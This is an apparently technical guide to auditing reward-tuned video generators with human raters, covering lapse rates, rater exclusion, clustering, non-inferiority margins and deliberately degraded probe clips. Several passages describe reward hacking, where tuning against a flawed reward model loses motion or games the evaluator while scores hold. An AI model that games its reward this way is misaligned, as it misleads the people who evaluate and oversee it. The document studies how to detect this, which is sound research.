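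The series has to include very obvious probes. The data contain almost no information about the lapse rate if few trials come from the flat top of the curve, according to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a package for fitting these curves. An error on the largest fault in a study isn't necessarily a lapse, since that fault may still be hard to see. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only the errors that would remain at the flat top. If the largest slowdown in the table were 30 per cent, the two groups would score 81 and 84 per cent on it, and the team could hardly tell them apart by that score.

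Ignoring lapses can also distort the rest of the curve. Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer completes six blocks of trials, blinks on the last trial, and guesses wrongly. The score for the strongest signal drops from 100 to 98 per cent. If λ is fixed at zero, this one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve has to flatten to make an error at the strongest signal more likely. If λ can vary, the estimate is still 1.062.

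Wichmann and Hill limit λ to between 0 and 0.06, and suggest that an observer who lapses more often needs to be encouraged or replaced. That range is reasonable for people in a laboratory, but paid online raters may lapse more. In the second column of predictions, where λ is 0.15, a limit of 0.06 would cause some of the lapses to be counted as weak sensitivity. A team should allow a wider range and check whether the estimate is at the limit.

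Inattention is more common than the lapse rate suggests, because half of the guesses are right. *Psychophysics with children* adjusts for this by treating one error in 16 easy trials as inattention on 12.5 per cent of trials, not 6.25. By the same reasoning, a λ of 0.15 implies that raters were guessing on 30 per cent of trials. This could mean that every rater guesses on 30 per cent of their trials or that 30 per cent of the raters guess on all of them.

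Two full freezes per rater are enough to tell whether all raters lapse equally or a fixed group guesses throughout. If every rater has a 15 per cent chance of missing each freeze, 2.25 per cent will miss both (0.15²), or about 5 raters in 200. If 30 per cent of raters guess throughout, with a 50 per cent chance of missing each freeze, 7.5 per cent of all raters will miss both (0.3 × 0.5²), or 15 in 200. If all raters lapse equally, excluding individuals would achieve little, and shorter sessions would work better.

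### Telling weak sensitivity from indifference

The curve shows which changes raters can see, and their earlier answers to the separate preference question show whether those changes bother them. If 90 per cent of raters correctly identify a clip slowed by 30 per cent, but only 52 per cent preferred the untouched version, an inability to see the slowing can't explain the near-even split.

An even split could mean that raters don't care, or that half of them like the slower clip and half dislike it. To find out which, the team can ask the preference question about the same pair twice, some time apart and with the sides swapped. Indifferent raters will repeat their choice about half the time, while raters with firm tastes will nearly always repeat it. If tastes are divided, the team should report this and not describe the clips as equivalent.

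### Correcting for raters who guess

If some raters guess on every trial, the team can estimate how much they have diluted the result. Let *q* be the share who guess. Everyone else passes an obvious probe, and half of the guessers pass by luck, so the pass rate is

(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2.

A pass rate of 80 per cent therefore means that *q* is 0.4. Suppose 62 per cent of all verdicts on the real pairs favour the original generator. The guessers split evenly, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of that 0.62. The remaining 0.42 comes from the 60 per cent of raters who were attentive, so 0.42/0.6 = 70 per cent of their verdicts favour the original.

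The correction divides the distance from 50 per cent by 1 − *q*, which here turns 12 points into 20. It can't reverse a preference, and an even split stays even however many raters guess. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so 7 points becomes almost 12. Estimating *q* adds further uncertainty. If the 80 per cent comes from 100 raters who each judged one obvious probe, the plausible range for *q* is about 0.24 to 0.56, and the corrected preference could lie anywhere from 66 to 77 per cent even if the 62 per cent were exact.

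The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Attentive raters never miss the obvious probe. If they miss 5 per cent, *q* is one third and the corrected preference is 68 per cent.
- Guessers choose each clip equally often. Balancing the sides achieves this even for someone who always presses "left".
- The people who guess on the probes also guess on the real pairs, and they do so throughout the session.
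- Raters have to choose one of the clips. If they can answer "same", a careless rater may press it every time, and the formula no longer applies.

The third assumption fails for raters whose screens stutter. They miss frozen clips but may still judge the real pairs carefully by the colours and faces in them. If this was true of everyone who failed, nobody was guessing on the real pairs, and the uncorrected 62 per cent was right.

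The correction also assumes that each rater either sees the fault or guesses. This resembles an older account of perception, high-threshold theory, which *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* contrasts with signal detection. High-threshold theory corrects a hit rate with the formula 1 − (1 − *H*)/(1 − *F*), which gives Ana 83 per cent and Ben 67, although Ben has the higher d′. The assumption seems close enough for a frozen clip that nobody could overlook while watching, but it isn't for mild probes, so the team should use d′ or the fitted curve for those.

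### The dispute over excluding raters

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the people who fail. *Careless Responding* argues for removal because careless answers often create or inflate findings, though psychologists have long assumed that they only add noise. Its reanalysis of data from three high-profile articles found that many of the published effects would have been larger, some dramatically, if the researchers had not screened their participants strictly.

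In a video study with rating scales, if some careless raters give every clip a 5 for both motion and picture quality while attentive raters average about 3, the two scores will appear to be related even if they aren't. In a forced choice between balanced pairs, careless answers instead hide real differences by pulling the result towards 50 per cent. This error is more dangerous for a team looking for damage from tuning, since it makes a worse generator look as good as the original.

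The argument against removing people who fail a check is that it can make groups differ when they were alike at the start. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers had dropped people for failing a check given after they were assigned to a condition. Aronow et al. repeated one of these studies, in which people read news stories about a planned strike on a terrorist laboratory. The stories differed in how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones, and the original researchers had dropped anyone who misremembered this.

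Aronow and colleagues kept all 2,733 participants, including those who failed the check. A moderate advantage for nuclear weapons then had almost the same effect on opinion as a large one, apparently because many of those who failed had read "moderate" as "large". Dropping these people had removed a real reaction to the story, and the study's main conclusion became stronger once they were included.

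Similar failure rates don't show that exclusion is harmless, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. Suppose 100 raters grade clips from the original generator and another 100 grade clips from the tuned one. Half of each group cares mostly about motion and gives every clip a 2, and the other half cares about the picture and gives every clip a 4. Both generators therefore average 3. Now suppose 20 people fail the check in each group, but in one group they all care mostly about motion and in the other they all care about the picture. The remaining raters average 3.25 in the first group and 2.75 in the second, so excluding people has created a half-grade difference between the generators.

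Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate limits on the average score of raters who would have passed whichever group they were in. For each group, they divide the other group's failure rate by this group's pass rate, here 0.20/0.80 = 25 per cent. Averaging the group's remaining scores without the top 25 per cent gives the lower limit, and averaging them without the bottom 25 per cent gives the upper. In the example, the limits are 3.0 to 3.67 for one group and 2.33 to 3.0 for the other, so the difference between the groups could be anything from zero, the true value, to 1.33 grades. If one group's failure rate is as high as the other's pass rate, the method gives no useful limits.

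A check is safe in this respect if the condition can't affect who passes it. Obvious probes are safe if they are shown before the groups see different material. Slowed probes shown afterwards may not be, since a group that has been watching slow clips may have adapted to them. The ordinary before-and-after study avoids the problem in its main comparison because every rater sees clips from both generators. The problem remains in the split design, where one group sees a damaged clip and the other sees the same clip undamaged.

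Excluding raters who fail changes whose opinions the study reports, even when the groups remain comparable. *Attention by design* found that checks removed more than 70 per cent of some samples. SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks*, a survey company's guide, points out that online samples already contain too many educated and interested people, and that removing those who fail makes this worse. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends adjusting for anything that affects both attentiveness and the answers. In a video study, this could include screen size, age or video-editing experience.

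Excluding raters also lets the team choose the rule that gives the result it wants. It could drop raters who miss one probe or only those who miss two, count freezes alone or shuffles as well, and set different limits on playback stalls. If five such rules each had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a false difference, the chance that at least one would do so is 23 per cent. The real figure would be lower because the rules keep many of the same raters, but still above 5 per cent. A team that hopes to find no difference could likewise choose a rule that shows none.

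A team can avoid this by preregistering the rule, which means publishing it with a date before collecting any answers. The rule should state which probes count, the pass mark, the playback limits and how to treat ties. The team should then report results separately for all raters, those who passed and those who failed. SurveyEngine recommends this comparison, building on advice from the political scientist Adam Berinsky and colleagues to present results at different levels of attention.

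If the original generator wins 56 per cent of verdicts among all raters, 60 per cent among those who passed and 50 per cent among those who failed, guessing is a good explanation for the gap. If those who failed instead prefer the tuned generator 65 to 35, they weren't guessing and may have been judging something other than motion. Excluding them would remove a real opinion.

### Clustering by rater and source clip

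Answers from the same rater or about the same source clip tend to be alike. This clustering makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow, as with the votes in Li and colleagues' study.

Suppose each of 100 raters judges four mild probes, the team made the probes from eight source clips, and 70 per cent of the 400 answers are correct. Each source clip then has 50 answers. If two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, and so do two answers about the same source clip, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of roughly

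1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 6.2.

The 400 answers give about as much information as 65 independent ones, so the margin of error grows from 4.5 percentage points to about 11. Most of the increase comes from having so few source clips.

| Design | Answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters, 8 source clips | 400 | 11.2 points |
| 200 raters, 8 source clips | 800 | 10.6 points |
| 100 raters, 16 source clips | 400 | 8.6 points |

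Doubling the number of source clips helps considerably and requires no more answers, whereas doubling the number of raters barely helps. The correlations here are illustrative, so a team should estimate its own from a pilot study.

The team can use a bootstrap to calculate an interval from real data. The software draws 100 raters at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and does the same with the source clips. It then recalculates the detection rate from the chosen raters' answers to the chosen clips, counting an answer more than once if its rater or clip was drawn more than once. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. All the versions of a source clip, from the untouched one to the full freeze, should stay together in each draw because they share the same scene. With only eight source clips, even this interval may be somewhat too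 narrow.

The same procedure works for d′, for the fitted curve and for the correction for guessing, as long as the software repeats the whole calculation in every round. The team also needs to use it for the verdicts on the real pairs, keeping the two clips made from each prompt together. If the team clusters the answers to its probes but not these verdicts, it will be overconfident about what its raters preferred.

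## Using probes to audit a reward-tuned generator

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a drug does no harm. If patients on the drug have no more side effects than patients on a placebo, the drug may be harmless, or the trial may have been unable to detect the harm. Researchers can find out which by including a treatment with a known effect. A video study can include a slowed or frozen clip for the same purpose.

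### Assay sensitivity

A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), usually known as ICH E10, sets out the implications. It is an international guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States.

Finding a difference shows that a trial was sensitive enough to detect one, but finding no difference doesn't show that it was. Researchers can sometimes rely on earlier trials for that evidence, if similar ones regularly detected the effect of a standard drug. But in conditions such as depression and anxiety, drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so past success is a poor guide. A safer design has three groups, which receive the new drug, a standard drug and a placebo. If the standard drug beats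 the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither does, the trial has failed and can't show whether the new drug works.

ICH E10 advises that a trial testing for a side effect ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. For example, researchers who test whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm often give some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens one part of the heartbeat. If they can't detect the antibiotic's effect, their failure to detect one from the new drug is little evidence that it has none.

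The FDA also warns that researchers have less incentive to be careful when they hope to find no difference than when they hope to find one, because careless work tends to hide differences. This applies to a team that wants to show that tuning did no damage, since careless answers from raters help its case.

In an audit of a video generator, the base generator (the generator before tuning) corresponds to the placebo, and the tuned generator corresponds to the new drug. Deliberately slowed clips from the base generator correspond to the treatment with the known side effect. The slowed clips have to be in the same study as the tuned clips, because raters from different recruitment sites can differ in what they notice.

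### Three comparisons

Nobody seems to have published an audit with the full design described here. The example is therefore a proposal, and its results are invented.

Suppose tuning has reduced a generator's average optical flow from 5 pixels to 2, a cut of 60 per cent. Optical flow is a software estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A cut this large is realistic, since Li, Gao and colleagues measured a 61 per cent loss of motion in one small group of edits. The team auditing the generator wants to know whether viewers notice the loss and whether they mind it.

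For each prompt, the team generates three clips:

- **Clip A** comes from the base generator.
- **Clip B** also comes from the base generator, but starts from different random noise.
- **Clip T** comes from the tuned generator and starts from the same noise as B, which tends to keep the two scenes similar.

The team then slows B until its flow matches the tuned clips' flow. At 0.4 times the original speed, everything moves 40 per cent as far between frames, so the flow should fall from 5 pixels to 2. But a five-second slowed copy covers only the first two seconds of the original, which may contain less motion than the rest. If the measured flow is 1.8 pixels, those two seconds must have averaged 4.5 at full speed, so the team should try a speed of 2/4.5, or 0.44, and measure again.

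Motion-compensated interpolation is the best way to slow the clips, and all the other clips should go through the same software at normal speed. A generator with a speed control might avoid the need for interpolation. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) describes one that produces clips whose optical flow closely follows the chosen speed, but clips from another generator would also look different in ways besides speed. Adding "slow motion" to the prompt is less reliable. In the paper's test with Wan2.1, prompts for slow and ultra-slow motion produced similar amounts of movement.

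Raters see three kinds of pair: A beside T, A beside the slowed B, and A beside the untouched B. Every pair shows two different clips for the same prompt, so the probes don't stand out. Each rater sees each prompt only once. In one session, raters say which clip in each pair is better. In a later session with new prompts, the same people say which clip moves less. They have to choose one clip from every pair in both sessions.

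### How many verdicts the audit needs

An even split between A and T is not enough, because a small study could easily produce one even if viewers mostly preferred the base generator. Under ICH E10, researchers decide in advance how large a loss the trial must rule out, which is called the margin. They can call the new treatment "non-inferior" only if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin. The margin must not exceed the smallest effect that the standard treatment reliably has, and is usually smaller.

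The team can use its slowed clips to set the margin. Suppose a pilot study shows that at least 65 per cent of verdicts favour A over the slowed B, which is 15 points above an even split. Half of that is 7.5 points. The audit then has to show that fewer than 57.5 per cent of verdicts favour A over T. If the two generators are really equal, the number of independent verdicts required is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.075² ≈ 349.

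Using 1.96 and 0.84 means that a generator whose loss equals the margin has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, while one with no loss has an 80 per cent chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when the split is even. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of verdicts needed.

Real verdicts aren't independent. For example, *Diffusion-DRF* collected 9,600 verdicts from only 200 prompts and 16 annotators. The tuned generator led by 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 19 that allows for clustering by prompt and annotator. If the verdicts had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 1.3 points instead of 7. The 9,600 verdicts therefore gave about as much precision as 350 independent ones, which is almost exactly the number the audit needs.

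Correlations of 0.3 between verdicts on the same prompt and 0.02 between verdicts from the same rater would explain a loss of this size, though other combinations would too. The table uses these values and assumes that each rater judges 24 pairs of A and T.

| Raters who see each pair | Prompts | Verdicts on A and T | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 510 | 22 |
| 3 | 240 | 720 | 30 |
| 16 | 130 | 2,080 | 87 |

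As with the source clips for probes, adding prompts is more efficient than adding raters per prompt, as long as clips take little compute to generate. The middle row is a reasonable compromise. If each of the 30 raters also judges six pairs with a slowed clip and six with two untouched base clips, a session has 36 pairs, and the slowed clips receive 180 verdicts. If 65 per cent of these favour A, the confidence interval runs from about 58 to 72 per cent. This is just above the 57.5 per cent limit, which would show that the study can detect a loss as large as the margin.

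### Reading the results

Suppose the audit produces these results.

| Pair | A is better | The other clip moves less |
|---|---|---|
| A beside untouched B | 51% | 50% |
| A beside slowed B | 66% | 91% |
| A beside T | 49% | 84% |

The top row is close to even, as it should be for two clips from the same generator. The 91 per cent was unlikely to be 100, because A and B differ in speed even before B is slowed, so in a few pairs the slowed B will still move more than A. The team can count those pairs from the optical flow.

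With 720 verdicts, the 49 per cent in the bottom row has an interval of roughly 44 to 54 per cent, so the tuned generator passes. A team that had shown only A beside T and asked only which was better would report that tuning did no harm. But raters could see that the tuned clips moved less, and they rated slowed clips lower when nothing else had changed. Something else about the tuned clips, such as a sharper picture, must have made up for the lost movement.

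The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much the loss of movement lowered the tuned clips' score. Under this model, a clip that wins a share *p* of its comparisons scores ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) higher than its rival. The untouched clips lead the slowed ones by ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66, and the tuned clips lead the base clips by ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. If losing movement also lowered the tuned clips' score by 0.66, the other effects of tuning must have raised it by 0.70. Without the loss of movement, the tuned generator would then win 1/(1 + e^−0.70), or 67 per cent, of its comparisons with the base generator. The tie may therefore be the result of a large improvement offset by the loss of movement.

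Other results would lead to other conclusions. In this table, "as good" means that the confidence interval stays within the margin.

| Raters on the slowed clips | Raters on the tuned clips | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Move less, worse | Move less, worse | Viewers see the loss and like the tuned clips less. Lost movement is a likely cause, but there may be others. |
| Move less, worse | Move less, as good or better | Other improvements offset the loss. The team can claim equal quality overall but not that movement survived. |
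| Move less, worse | Move as much, as good | Viewers would have noticed a uniform slowdown of this size, so the flow probably fell for another reason, such as less camera shake. |
| Move less, as good | Move less, as good | Viewers see slower movement and either don't mind it or disagree about it. |
| No difference seen | No difference seen | The study could not detect the slowing, so the ties say nothing about movement. |
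| No difference seen | Worse | The tuned clips have a visible fault, but probably not slowness. |

*PhyMotion* (2026) comes close to addressing the movement question. The paper tunes a generator with a reward for physically plausible human movement. Three annotators judged whether each of 500 clips, half of them from the tuned generator, was too fast, well paced or too slow. The share they called too slow rose from 3 per cent before tuning to 8 per cent after. If these are shares of clips, the counts are about 8 and 20 out of 250, and the interval for the increase is roughly 1 to 9 percentage points.

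The paper concludes that the motion became modestly slower but did not collapse. The annotators found a difference, so the evidence of slowing doesn't depend on probes, but the claim that it was modest does, because people judge the speed of a single clip poorly. If the annotators noticed only half of the slow clips, the true share of slow clips would have risen from 6 to 16 per cent. A few deliberately slowed clips would have shown how many they missed.

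### Matching the probe to the suspected fault

A hold-2 clip would be a poor substitute for the slowed clip in this audit, because it tests whether raters notice jerkiness, not reduced movement. If raters notice the jerkiness but see no difference between the base and tuned clips, the team knows only that the tuned clips aren't noticeably jerky.

The best human results so far are for jerky clips. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) kept only 8 to 12 of a clip's 81 frames and held each for about half a second. Raters preferred the original's movement in 93 per cent of 45 pairs. Neither this study nor the one by Li, Gao and colleagues measured whether people notice a smooth loss of movement.

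*IsoVRBench* requires an artificial fault to be visible to people, to change only the property under test, and to produce a clip that looks like something a generator could make. For an audit, the probe must also have the fault suspected in the tuned clips. Average optical flow can't establish this, because several different changes to a clip can reduce it by 60 per cent.

| What tuning did | A matching probe |
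|---|---|
| Everything moves at 40 per cent of its former speed | Slow every base clip to that speed |
| Three clips in five stop, and the rest are unchanged | Freeze three base clips in five |
| People make smaller gestures at the same pace | Use base clips in which the gestures are already small |
| The camera stops moving, but the subject doesn't | Stabilise the base clips with editing software |

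Before making any probes, the team should therefore look at how flow varies between clips, and at the movement of the subject and the camera separately. In Su and colleagues' run, the number of clips that counted as moving fell from 49 to 20. That run was probably closer to the second row than the first, so slowing every base clip would have imitated it poorly.

### The masking test

The estimate that tuning gave up a large improvement assumes that raters penalize a slow clip equally however good the picture looks. They may penalize it less when the picture is beautiful, because the beauty could distract them from the movement or make the slowness look like a deliberate style. The masking test checks this by slowing the tuned generator's own clips and showing them beside A.

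If the effects of picture and movement simply add up, slowing T should lower its score by 0.66, as it did for B. T's lead over A would then fall from 0.04 to −0.62, and it would win 35 per cent of comparisons instead of 51. If it still wins 45 per cent, its score has dropped by only 0.24, little more than a third of the drop for B. The movement question can help to explain the smaller drop. If raters identify the slowed T as moving less only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the slowed B, the better picture makes the slowing harder to see. If they identify both equally often, they notice the slowing in T but penalise it less.

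The test is fair only if slowing removes the same amount of movement from both clips. Slowing by 60 per cent removes 3 pixels of flow from a clip with a flow of 5 pixels, but only 1.2 from a clip with a flow of 2. The team should use base and tuned clips with similar flow, for example between 3 and 4 pixels. The tuned generator will rarely produce clips with that much movement, so the result may not hold for its other clips. Tuned clips that are already static can't be tested this way.

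Raters do confuse picture quality with movement quality. Li, He and colleagues kept some frames of each clip fixed, had the generator redraw the movement between them, and asked raters which version had the better visual quality. Raters had a preference in 20 pairs and chose the original in 17 of them. When they compared single frames instead, they preferred the original in none of 17 corresponding pairs. Bad movement had apparently lowered their opinion of pictures that were just as good. The experiment didn't test the reverse effect, masking, in which good pictures would raise raters' opinion of the movement. But it does suggest that raters won't judge picture and movement independently even if they are asked to score them separately. To find out whether tuning has really improved the picture, the team should show raters stills.

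### Running the probes through the reward model

The team should also score every probe and its untouched clip with the reward model used for tuning. A fault that raters miss but the model penalises needs a different response from one that raters catch but the model does not penalise.

| | Model scores the untouched clip higher | Model scores both equally or prefers the probe |
|---|---|---|
| **People catch the fault** | Tuning is less likely to cause the fault, and raters should notice if it does. | Tuning can cause the fault without losing reward, but raters should notice. The reward model needs repair. |
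| **People miss the fault** | The model is the better detector, though the fault may not matter to viewers. | Neither will reveal the fault, so the team needs a direct measurement such as optical flow. |

The results for held frames and for static or reordered videos suggest that the top right cell is a common case. In *IsoVRBench*, people judged 45 pairs of an original clip and a version with its segments reordered, and preferred the original every time. VideoReward, the best of nine reward models, preferred the original in 60.8 per cent of the full set of 1,000 pairs. The benchmark takes its reordered clips from the 1,000 originals with the most movement, so people would probably do worse on a typical clip, and worse still on clips from a generator whose output has lost its motion.

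The team should use the same settings for this check as it did for tuning, because a reward model that catches a fault at 32 frames may have missed it during tuning at ten. VideoReward normally samples ten frames from a five-second clip. Given more frames, it improved from 71.6 to 82.3 per cent on held frames, but only from 60.8 to 66.1 per cent on reordered ones.

A reward model that scores faulty clips about the same as the originals fails to prevent the fault, but one that scores them higher will push the generator towards it. VisionReward scored the original above the reordered clip in 47.4 per cent of the pairs it didn't tie, which is close to chance. The figure across all pairs was only 27.7 per cent because it often gave both clips the same score. VideoScore v1.1 scored the clip with held frames above the original in 60 per cent of the pairs it didn't tie.

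Even the top left cell is no guarantee, because a high score for something else can outweigh the penalty. Li, He and colleagues trained two reward models on artificial faults, which raised their accuracy on reordered clips to 84.9 and 89.5 per cent. They then tuned a five-billion-parameter Wan generator with each. On VBench-2.0, its score for producing movements in the requested order was 19.9 before tuning, and 17.7 and 13.8 afterwards. With 181 test videos, these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that tuning improved the order of events, even though both reward models could detect reordered clips.

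People preferred these two tuned generators to a third, which the researchers had tuned with VideoReward, in 56 and 57 per cent of verdicts. Three rounds of judging the same pairs agreed only 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. The generators may have been nearly equal, or the raters may have been unable to see the differences. Li, He and colleagues had already shown in a separate study that people can see their artificial faults. They could have told which explanation was right by mixing pairs with those faults into the comparison of generators.

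### Are artificial faults realistic enough?

Interpolation software slows the whole probe clip uniformly, but a runner in a tuned generator's clip may sway on the spot, or take normal steps without getting anywhere, while the background drifts past. Raters who catch the uniform slowdown may overlook this. They may also catch the probe only because interpolation has smeared its edges. In either case, the detection rate for the probe would be a poor estimate of the rate for the real fault.

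Having the base generator make the fault removes some of this difference. For example, the generator itself produced the faults in the *IsoVRBench* clips with redrawn movement. A team could also use clips from a generator that has clearly been over-tuned, but the most direct solution is to add clips with natural faults that trained annotators have identified.

*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of such clips called VidMotion, with 5,713 clips from nine generators and 1,166 real videos. Each clip comes with the name of one moving object to watch. The 21 annotators completed training and a trial assessment. Three of them scored each clip from 1 to 5 for whether the object kept its shape and identity, whether it moved continuously, and whether its movement was physically plausible. If they saw a fault, they also chose its causes from a list of 12.

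Because several generators used the same prompts, a team can pair a clip that scored badly for movement with one that scored well. Raters who consistently choose the better clip can see at least some natural faults. However, this test has no untouched clip for comparison, and the two clips also differ in scenery and picture quality. The team therefore needs many pairs and should choose ones with similar-looking frames.

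VidMotion is also biased towards obvious faults, because Zhan and colleagues kept a cause only if all three annotators had chosen it. If each annotator has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing a fault, all three will notice it only 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). The faults that were kept are easier to see than average, so raters' success at spotting them will overstate the raters' sensitivity. Annotators agreed least on continuity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for shape and identity and 0.74 for plausibility.

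The collection is least suitable for the fault in this audit, because none of the three scores measures how much an object moves. A man who should be running but only shifts his weight could keep his shape, move smoothly and break no physical law. Zhan and colleagues also gave AI models the same scoring task, and even told them that a mostly static object "is not necessarily poor" if it suits the scene.

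A team that suspects tuning has reduced movement should therefore label some of its own clips. It can choose prompts that call for a lot of movement and have trained annotators mark the clips from the tuned generator that show too little. The annotators should be trained to ignore how good the picture looks. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for physical realism, includes a short training module that teaches a similar distinction between what looks plausible and what is physically correct. The team's annotators only select the clips. The raters in the audit should not receive such training, since the aim is to learn what they notice without it.

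Trained annotators can miss faults, and they will disagree about how much movement a prompt requires. Slowed clips avoid both problems because the team knows exactly what it changed. If raters catch the slowed clips and the naturally faulty ones equally well, the slowed clips are probably a fair test of how well raters catch this generator's faults. If they catch 90 per cent of the slowed clips but only 60 per cent of the natural ones, the slowed clips are too easy, and the team should use the lower figure when it decides how much weight to give a tie.

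The reward model should not be trained on either set of clips. Zhan and colleagues warn that a generator tuned against their evaluator could learn to score higher without making objects move more realistically. Similarly, a reward model trained on the audit's probes would pass the audit more easily, even if it still missed the generator's other faults.
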